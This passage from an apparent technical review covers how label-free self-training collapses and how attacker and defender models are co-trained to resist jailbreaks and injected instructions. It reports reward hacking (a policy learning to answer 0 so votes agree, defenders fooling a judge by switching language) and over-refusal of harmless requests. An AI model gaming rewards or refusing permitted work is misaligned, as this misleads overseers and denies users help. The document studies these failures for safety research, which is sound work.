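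Self-judging may not be the only cause. When the DICE team instead trained Zephyr for two rounds on a fixed set of human preferences, its win rate fell from 13.4 to 5.0 per cent, well below its starting point. Evidently, repeated training on the same material can do harm even without self-judging, and DICE reused its prompts every round. The team suggests that new prompts might reduce the drop. It reports no sustained improvement beyond three rounds.

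### What a majority vote does to a wrong answer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a vote among the policy's own answers instead of scores. The policy answers a question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent, and various other wrong answers 20 per cent. With enough samples, the leading wrong answer wins the vote. Suppose also that each update doubles the odds of the winning answer and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged.

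| Updates | Leading wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) | Other answers (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 62.1 | 24.1 | 13.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 14.9 | 8.5 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.96 |

The reward more than doubles while the policy almost stops giving the right answer. Each vote favours the wrong answer more than the last, so the reward never corrects the error. If the right answer had started at 45 per cent and the wrong one at 35, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 96 per cent. Training makes the policy more certain of whatever answer it already prefers, which raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers it when it is wrong.

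Chance also matters at the start. With 64 samples, as in TTRL's original recipe, the right answer would still win the first vote almost one time in five.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a similar result for a closely related reward, the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Unless something pushes the policy towards variety, it almost always ends up on the answer that was most common at the start. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, prove a version for majority votes, but their model treats all wrong answers as one, so the policy learns the right answer only if that answer's probability starts above 50 per cent. This threshold is too high when the wrong answers are scattered, because a right answer with 45 per cent can still win the vote.

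When a label is wrong, some rewards can still be right, because wrong answers that don't match the label correctly earn nothing. In the example, 20 per cent of the rewards are right at first, but only 1.3 per cent are after five updates. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TTRL. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 per cent, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70 per cent. Since every reward is correct when the label is, these figures imply that the share of correct rewards on questions with wrong labels fell from about 83 to 33 per cent. Those questions lost most of their useful signal because the model's answers had become less varied.

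### Signs of collapse in longer runs

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with two other label-free methods, which reward the policy for being confident about each next word. All three collapsed on two sets of mathematics questions, MATH (7,500 questions) and DAPO-14k (about 14,000). Under majority voting, the reward reached its maximum early, while label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

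Answer length helped to tell the failures apart. With majority voting, answers became very short. With one of the confidence rewards, the policy repeated the same text until it reached the length limit.

In one printed example, the problem is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction that simplifies to 109/33. The policy trained by majority vote correctly works out 142, then gives 0 as its final answer. It can still do the mathematics but has learned to answer 0, which is an easy way to make every vote unanimous.

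In Yang and colleagues' experiments, TTRL worked for a while and then collapsed late in training, and label accuracy fell as well. It finished about 22 points below their own method on MATH-500 for both a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Their main results table barely shows the collapse. TTRL is only 2.0 points behind on MATH-500 for Qwen and 4.6 behind for Llama, so the scores probably come from checkpoints saved before it. *Co-rewarding* also seems to use an earlier checkpoint, since it reports 78.6 per cent on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter policy whose validation curve had collapsed.

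### Labels from a slower copy or a different model

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of separating the labels from the policy. In the first, another language model rewrites each question, and the vote on one version supplies the label for the other. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, which the team suggests is because MATH questions can be rewritten in more varied ways. Rewriting also offers little protection against a policy that answers 0 to everything, because the vote is then the same for both versions.

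In the second method, a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher, votes on the labels. It moves 1 per cent of the way towards the policy at the first step and 0.01 per cent at the last. If the policy stayed fixed, the teacher would close half the gap in about 69 steps at the first rate and about 6,900 at the last. Training stayed stable on both sets of questions, and label accuracy rose steadily.

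The team also tried a fixed teacher, which is close to a frozen-verifier control. Its labels could neither deteriorate nor improve. After training on DAPO-14k, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 88.4 per cent on GSM8K with the fixed teacher and 94.0 per cent with one that was updated during training.

A moving teacher still learns from the policy, so it may delay a collapse without preventing it. The published curves cover only about 300 steps. A slowly moving copy also did not prevent forgetting in Hong, Liu and colleagues' agents.

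*Co-RL* trains two models at the same time, without shared weights, and uses each model's majority answer as the other's label. In Yang and colleagues' simplified theory, with equal learning rates, both models learn the right answer to a question if their initial chances of giving it add up to more than 100 per cent. If the sum is less than 100 per cent, both learn the wrong answer.

Suppose the first model is right 35 per cent of the time. A second model that is right 80 per cent of the time corrects it, but if the second is right only 60 per cent of the time, both end up wrong, even though the second would have learned the right answer by itself. Pairing therefore helps when the model that is right tends to be more certain than the one that is wrong.

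Pairs of models that disagreed more did better. By the end of training, the two models' votes matched on 79.8 per cent of questions if they came from the same family and 68.4 per cent if they came from different families. When one model also saw rewritten questions, the figure was 60.4 per cent. Across 12 runs, lower agreement correlated with larger gains over TTRL (correlation 0.88). But the gains were modest. Averaged over four models and seven tests, accuracy was 49.8 per cent for the most varied pairs and 47.9 per cent for TTRL.

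Agreement between the two models is easy to log and needs no answer key. If it approaches 100 per cent, the models are effectively no longer giving independent verdicts, unless both are getting everything right.

### A verifier trained on the votes

CoVerRL adds a check on the vote. One model both solves the questions and verifies the solutions:

1. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
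2. It then reads up to eight solutions that reach this answer and judges each one. If at least half of the verdicts are negative, the question is left out of that update.
3. For the questions that remain, the model trains to call solutions with the majority answer correct and a solution with the least common answer incorrect, using equal numbers of each.
4. It also learns to revise solutions that it has judged incorrect.

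The verifier became more selective with training, although it learns from the same votes it is supposed to check and could easily have learned to approve whatever was popular. The share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from about 22 to nearly 50 per cent, while it rejected only about 5 per cent of correct ones. Label accuracy rose from 75 to 88 per cent.

Much of that rise could come from dropping questions. If the votes are right on 75 per cent of questions, and the verifier discards half of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the right ones, 85 per cent of the remaining labels are right even if the policy has learned nothing. Accuracy on MATH-500 is better evidence of learning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0 per cent on its first attempt, compared with 65.1 for TTRL. After revising its answers, it scored 71.9.

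When Pan and colleagues stopped training the verifier role, first-attempt accuracy fell to 64.6 per cent, below the 67.1 per cent they got by removing the filter. This suggests that filtering with a poor verifier can be worse than not filtering at all.

In another comparison, Pan's group combined majority-vote labels with an existing method for training a model to verify and revise its work, but did not balance the verifier's training examples. The verifier came to reject nearly everything, as in *RL Tango*. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45 per cent to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too. The group attributes CoVerRL's stability to the balanced examples, but the two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

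Two passes over MATH in batches of 64 take only about 235 steps. Even TTRL finished well above the untrained model in these runs, so the runs may have ended before the kind of late collapse that Yang's group saw.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

The 45-to-35 example treats each question separately, so it can't explain why a policy would answer 0 to all of them. It also can't explain why label-free training was stable on up to 128 questions but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more, as He and colleagues found in 2026.

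Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for both. In the basic model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus to question $i$ are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, while $v$ affects every question, as a general preference for a certain number or format might. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strong the shared effect is. With votes among three samples, the average change is

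$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,\qquad F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $p$ is the probability of plus, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions.

The first term makes the policy more certain of its current favourite answer to each question. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each question comes up less often. The second term combines the signals from all questions. If half of them lean towards plus and half towards minus, it starts at zero, but random sampling soon tilts it one way. The tilt grows while most questions are undecided, meaning here that the favourite answer has a probability below about 79 per cent. With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so the tilt has more time to grow and can eventually reverse the questions that lean the other way.

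In the simulations, collapse became likely above roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\left(F^*/F(a)\right)},$$

where $F^*\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$ and $a$ is the initial size of the log-odds. If $\lambda=0.1$ and every favourite starts at 62 per cent, the formula gives about 510 questions, close to the 536 in the simulations. If every question were as uncertain as the 45-to-35 example, ignoring its other answers, the threshold would be about 230. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

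Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Collapse became more common as the number of training questions grew. A version of the network with no shared direction never collapsed, but it began to collapse when Ding added back a shared bias. This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network.

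The model was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. A simulation based on measurements taken before training predicted the outcome correctly in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the formula is not a sound basis for choosing a safe number of training questions.

Counting how often the policy gives the same final answer to different questions would catch a collapse onto 0, but it can miss other failures. When Ding added a reward for keeping plus and minus equally common, the network's answers stayed balanced but followed a pattern unrelated to the sums. Its accuracy still fell to chance, which only an outside grader would reveal.

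### Preventing a collapse and undoing one

A common remedy is to add an exploration term to the training objective, which keeps the policy's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong this term must be for a single question. In their model, it pulls all answers towards equal probability, and a coefficient $c$ sets its strength.

With ten possible answers and majority votes among 16 samples, even a policy with evenly spread answers collapses when the amount of exploration, $c$, is below 0.363, and even a collapsed policy recovers when $c$ is above 0.766. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. At $c=0.5$, for example, evenly spread answers stay spread, but a collapsed policy stays collapsed. Undoing a collapse therefore takes about twice as much exploration as preventing one. These figures come from calculations for policies with one leading answer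 and nine equally likely others.

The amount needed to prevent a collapse rises as the policy becomes more certain. For the reward based on agreement with another sample, a policy whose leading answer has a share $M$ below one half avoids collapse if

$$c>\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers and all the others are equally likely. With ten answers, the threshold is about 0.18 when the leader has 20 per cent and 0.28 when it has 45 per cent. It is therefore cheaper to add exploration at the start than to wait for signs of trouble. If a run has already collapsed, going back to an earlier checkpoint is probably easier than trying to rescue the current policy.

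The coefficient needed to undo a collapse depends on the training algorithm. It roughly doubles if GRPO divides the vote's reward by the group's spread but leaves the exploration term undivided. A coefficient that works in one training setup may therefore be too weak in another.

Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. On the 45-to-35 question, it could keep the right answer among the samples but would never make it the most common answer. Hwang and Hwang saw a similar trade-off when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it made a single attempt less accurate than under ordinary TTRL. This trade-off is worthwhile only if something else, such as a separate verifier, can pick out the right answer later.

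### Why these loops collapse without circling

In the $xy$ game, the players circle because their aims conflict. Majority voting has no such conflict, since the policy gets more reward when its answers match its own majority vote. Each update therefore makes the votes more unanimous. Once every sample gives the same answer, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no learning signal and the policy stops changing.

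Hwang and Hwang prove that training on the agreement reward with exploration always settles. One mathematical quantity keeps rising until the policy stops changing, so the policy can't return to an earlier state. In Yang's theory of paired models, training also reaches a fixed point from every starting position. Both results assume very small steps and labels from the current models. A slow teacher violates the second assumption, so the proofs don't rule out oscillation in that design, although Zhang's team reports none.

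The evidence is weaker for models that score their own answers in words. DICE's win rates rose for two rounds and fell in the third, which could be the start of a lasting decline or half of a cycle. Each round took only 300 training steps on a machine with eight graphics processors, so running several more to find out would take little compute.

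## Training attackers and defenders together

In an attack loop, the attacker earns reward by making the defender misbehave. Developers use these loops to teach models to refuse harmful requests, even when they are disguised, and to ignore injected instructions. An outsider plants these instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

Early loops ran in separate rounds. In MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming, 2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues trained an attacker, used its successful prompts to train the defender, and repeated the process. Newer systems usually update both models within one run.

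### Who earns reward for what

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a prompt and the defender answers it. A separate judge model then decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

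The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker gets the opposite of both. If each reward is worth 1 point, the defender's main outcomes are as follows.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harmlessness | Correct refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
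| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the second reward, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing every prompt. If half the prompts are harmless, refusing them all averages 1 point under these rules, while always responding correctly averages 2.

Training can make a model refuse too much. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that a defence trained only on adversarial prompts learned to start answers with refusals, even for harmless requests. Given such an opening, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused a school mathematics question that it would otherwise have answered correctly. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, a safety-training method that doesn't use their game. It almost eliminated harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but cut the share of harmless requests the model answered on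 the XSTest test from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless prompts. It makes the harmless ones look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses them. It earns extra reward when a harmful prompt stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless after rewriting, so the defender keeps training on both kinds.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of the game reaches equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can always score at least zero. But a defender that refuses every prompt is also safe according to the judge, so the theorem doesn't rule out excessive refusals. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

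Another problem with giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward is that the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). In their method, AdvGame, the attacker does better when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so it gains nothing from gibberish.

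When attacks are injected instructions, the user's task keeps defenders from succeeding just by stopping work. Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red project rewards defenders for both resisting the attack and completing that task.

### The judge as a third player

The judge in these loops normally stays fixed, so either model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Some attackers in the GPT-Red project won by finding ambiguous tasks in which the automatic grader counted a reasonable response as a failure. A defender could also fool the judge by switching languages, so in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, a program cancels the defender's reward if more than 30 per cent of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin. A change in attack success can therefore come from the judge's errors as well as from either model's skill.

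Liu and colleagues tested whether the safety gains came from exploiting the judge used in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different judge and scored it with the original one. If exploitation explained the gains, the switch should have made these scores worse, but they were better on eight of 11 safety measures than when the original judge had supplied the training rewards. Attack success also fell in tests scored by other judges. This is good evidence of a real safety gain, although several judges could still miss the same failures.

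Paulus and colleagues use a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they assign scores. Comparing responses should reduce noise, but it doesn't remove biases the judge applies consistently.

### Reading the dips in GPT-Red's attack success

Wallace and colleagues studied training dynamics in controlled experiments where the defender had to follow a high-priority instruction when a lower-priority message contradicted it. The attacker started from an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without the usual safety limits, and the defender started from a smaller GPT-5-series model. In each iteration, the attacker tested draft attacks on the defender before submitting one. Automatic checks gave invalid attacks zero reward, and reinforcement learning then updated both models.

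The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy. Wallace and colleagues call this pattern healthy, but an attacker that kept returning to the same few strategies could produce the same dips, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether the training was healthy.

Their other measurements make cycling seem less likely. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose steadily, which is evidence against arms-race drift. Robustness also rose faster and ended higher than when the defender trained against attackers that never updated.

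However, the held-out tests were not fully independent. OpenAI's set has six benchmarks for direct attacks, where the hostile text arrives in a message to the model. OpenAI's own attackers produced most of the attacks in five of them, and the sixth came from an online game played by people. An average over several benchmarks can also rise while an old weakness returns on one of them.

The cross-play test provides stronger evidence against cycling. Later attackers did better against nearly all saved defenders, whereas in the invented cycling example the newest attacker had lost its advantage over the first defender. Early attackers were weak, which suggests that later defenders had not become vulnerable to them again. Complex strategies also appeared only late in training, so the attacker seems to have developed new strategies rather than cycling through a fixed set.

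These experiments therefore support the "healthy" reading fairly well. The main gap in the evidence is whether defenders forget, because Wallace and colleagues discuss the grid mainly as a test of whether attackers do.

Other studies found that a changing attacker produces a better defender. When *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) froze the attacker, attacks on the resulting defender succeeded 12.8 per cent more often than with the full method. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed set of attacks. On disguised harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak, the self-play model gave harmful answers 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for the model trained on fixed attacks.

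### What OpenAI changed in the final run

OpenAI trained GPT-Red in a much larger run, which used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT-5 model. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and trained on many more kinds of task, including attacks through web pages, emails, code and images. Its opponents were past models up to and including GPT-5.5.

The paper describes GPT-Red and its defenders as training simultaneously, but doesn't specify which defenders were updated in the final run. If all the defenders were frozen, the run trained only the attacker, against a varied group of fixed opponents, and its stability is weak evidence about co-training. The dips, the rising robustness and the cross-play results all come from the smaller experiments.

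OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2, so the process resembles MART's rounds, spread over several product releases. In a test based on a 2025 public attack competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4 per cent against GPT-5.6. When the team replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models.

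The apparent improvement may not be due entirely to GPT-Red, because the models also differ in size, general ability and other training. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes those attacks a less independent test. The human-written attacks from the same competition are a better outside check. After the team corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them.

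The paper omits information needed to judge the loop's stability. It has no training curves for the final run and no repeats of the self-play training with different seeds. It lists over-refusal as a measure but gives no figures. It gives only a few sentences and no data on an experiment that trained only the attacker. OpenAI also chose which experiments to publish about its own product, and outsiders can't rerun them without its internal models.

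### Attackers that keep using the same idea

In preliminary experiments with one defender, GPT-Red's attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weakness. They trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to individual defenders.

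All nine defenders were frozen, so the variety came from having several opponents, not from opponents that kept changing. The attacks' failure to transfer shows only that they differed between defenders, and the attacker could still have relied on one kind of attack for each defender.

Liu and colleagues found that a changing opponent also helped keep attacks varied. When they trained only the attacker, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent in self-play. Overall, the attacks were as varied as an even split among 1.9 tactics in attacker-only training and 4.6 in self-play. But a changing opponent was not enough by itself, since self-play without private reasoning before each move produced the least varied attacks of all.

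In Microsoft's June study, attackers used a narrower range of strategies as co-training went on. The team tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choices varied. One improved attack diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other stabilised entropy but left the dominant strategy unchanged, so entropy can stay steady even when strategies have become less varied.

To isolate the defender's effect more directly, a later experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared an attacker and defender trained together with an attacker facing a frozen defender, and with a co-trained pair whose attacker learned at half the usual rate. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same request, as a percentage of the untrained attacker's average. Success is the percentage of attacks that worked on the untrained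 defender.

| Measure | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, iteration 12 | 89 | 50 | 100 |
| Diversity, iteration 24 | 55 | 52 | 71 |
| Success, iteration 12 | 50 | 61 | 16 |
| Success, iteration 24 | 84 | 67 | 53 |

Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. The delay is uncertain, because each version ran with only one seed. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical setups until the first defender update, but their diversity scores already differed by about 16 points by then. The frozen run also began with two unusually large updates to the attacker, which may have made it narrow earlier.

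The co-trained attacker's diversity rose at first, reaching 114 per cent of its starting value at iteration 7. If Tava had stopped at iteration 8, the attacker would have looked highly successful and more varied than at the start.

The reward probably causes the narrowing. The attacker earns reward only for success, and from the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. In all three runs, new attacks that most resembled a past success were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to work than other new attacks during the first 12 iterations. Training therefore steadily favored repetition. Tava did not change the reward, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

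In the co-trained run, an attack benefited from resembling a past success about as much just after a defender update as between updates. The defender was evidently not blocking the approaches the attacker was using, perhaps because each update lasted only about 12 steps. The defender's training measure did not show this problem. From round 8 onwards, each update moved the defender towards the preferred response on all of the last 20 training pairs, but 57 to 65 per cent of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded in the final iterations.

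Different measures of diversity can also give different results. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, three co-trained attackers all kept 61 to 63 per cent of their original diversity, but one ended with 79 per cent of its successes in a single family of attacks, while another spread them over four families with 17 to 32 per cent each. Attacks within a family can become more alike even when the mix of families stays broad.

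It is unclear why Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied while those in the two Microsoft projects did not. Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 starting prompts, whereas Tava's attackers practised on the same 96 requests throughout each run. Self-RedTeam also used private reasoning, shared weights and a different learning algorithm. A run that changed only the number of requests would be a good first test.

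### Alternating updates and the cost in refusals

*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains the attacker and defender as separate models, switching between them every ten steps. A language model judge scores how fully the defender's answer meets the harmful goal, from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward rises with this score, and the defender receives 1 minus the score. On harmless prompts, the defender receives a helpfulness score instead.

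The attacker first trains against a fixed model. Without this preparation, the defender gets ahead because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Some sneaky provers had the same problem. With the preparation, the attacker's rewards start high and fall as the defender improves. Both models' rewards then fluctuate until they level off after about 500 steps, while helpfulness stays high.

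Rewards that level off are consistent with a stable loop, but the study reports no cross-play grid to test for stability. Its tests of individual components ran for only 300 steps, fewer than the main run needed to settle. The study calls these shorter runs stable because helpfulness stayed high in all of them.

The method's components affected how consistent the results were. Over three seeds, the full method's defender gave harmful answers to an average of 21.8 per cent of disguised requests in WildJailbreak, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. When the attacker was not prepared first, the average rose to 32.1 per cent and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. Switching between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten gave a similar average of 22.9 per cent, so the length of each turn may matter less than starting with a capable attacker.

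The two main co-trained defenders show that greater safety can have drawbacks. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but one trained against an attacker of the same size and the other against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The numbers are percentages.

| Defender | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
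| Before co-training | 85.9 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| 7-billion attacker | 31.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 14-billion attacker | 21.2 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

With the larger attacker, refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent. The helpfulness curve did not show this increase. During training, the attacker rewrote the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones, so the defender may have learned to treat disguise as a reason to refuse. Having the attacker rewrite harmless prompts too, as Self-RedTeam does, could plausibly fix this.

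These figures come from the end of training, so they don't show whether refusals were still increasing. If refusals rose once and then levelled off, the increase would be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but if they kept rising while robustness stayed flat, it would be drift. Testing every saved version of the defender on harmless requests that resemble attacks would show which happened.

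How often a model trained with Self-RedTeam refuses harmless requests also depends on the method's design. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 98.4 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests before training and 93.6 per cent afterwards. Without private reasoning, it answered only 52.8 per cent. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender, reports large safety gains without excessive refusals.

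Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 96.0 per cent of harmless XSTest requests after self-play. The Microsoft study, using figures from Paulus and colleagues, gives 82.8 per cent for Self-RedTeam with the same starting model. Differences in training settings or in the test could explain the gap, so a rise in refusals is best measured against the starting model within a single study.

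The studies also disagree about the learning algorithm. According to the Microsoft team, Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for training an attacker and defender together. Paulus and colleagues instead trained on preferences between responses sampled from slowly changing copies of both models. They report that sampling from these copies made training much more stable. The Microsoft team got GRPO to work with a prepared attacker and separate scaling for each type of reward, so GRPO may not be the cause of the instability. However, no experiment compares the two full setups while changing only the algorithm.

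### When an old attack works again

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, identify two problems in co-training that they say reinforce each other. The attacker settles on a few strategies, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. They measure forgetting by checking whether attacks that succeeded in an earlier round succeed more often now than they did then.

That measure can miss a returning weakness. Suppose an attack works 90 per cent of the time in round 1, 10 per cent in round 3 and 80 per cent in round 6. Because 80 per cent is below the round 1 rate, the measure shows no forgetting, although the defender has lost most of the resistance it gained. Comparing the current success rate with the lowest rate since the attack first appeared would reveal the rise of 70 percentage points.

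To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes old attacks into the defender's training. Each stored attack has a count of successes $s$ and failures $f$, which give an estimate of how dangerous it still is:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

Attacks with high or uncertain estimates are more likely to return to training. Both counts shrink by 10 per cent each round, so recent results matter more. By default, the system deletes an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts total more than 2.

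Under these settings, an attack can disappear quickly. A new attack starts with one success and no failures. If the defender resists it once in each of the next two rounds, and each replay counts as one trial, the estimate falls to about 0.38 and the counts add up to 2.71, so the system deletes the attack. Deleting such attacks keeps training focused on those that still work, but offers little protection if one returns after a long absence.

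Another option is to keep old attackers, which can adapt their attacks to a new target. *CoER* (2026) does this for injected instructions. It runs its saved attackers against two teacher models, then trains the defender on the cases where the teacher resisted the attack and still finished its task.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) gives the clearest count of cycles, but in a different kind of contest, where a language model writes small programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer. A cycle is a set of three programs that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Evolving programs against a history of ten opponents instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. This result supports keeping past opponents, but it doesn't show how often trained attackers and defenders cycle, because the language model's weights never changed.

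Short runs are poor evidence of either stability or instability. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and defender for three rounds. The average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115, which the paper calls the mark of a converging game, but two shrinking improvements are too few to establish convergence. In the same rounds, the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51 to 76 per cent, which alone would have suggested that the defender was losing, while a score that also reflects the quality of the harmful answers fell from 0.47 to 0.22.

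Developers can also test each new model on attacks that worked before. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes running such tests with jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, along with new rounds of testing by its latest automated attackers. Replaying a stored attack takes little compute, but it may miss a slightly reworded version. Running the old attackers again on the new model would help find those versions.
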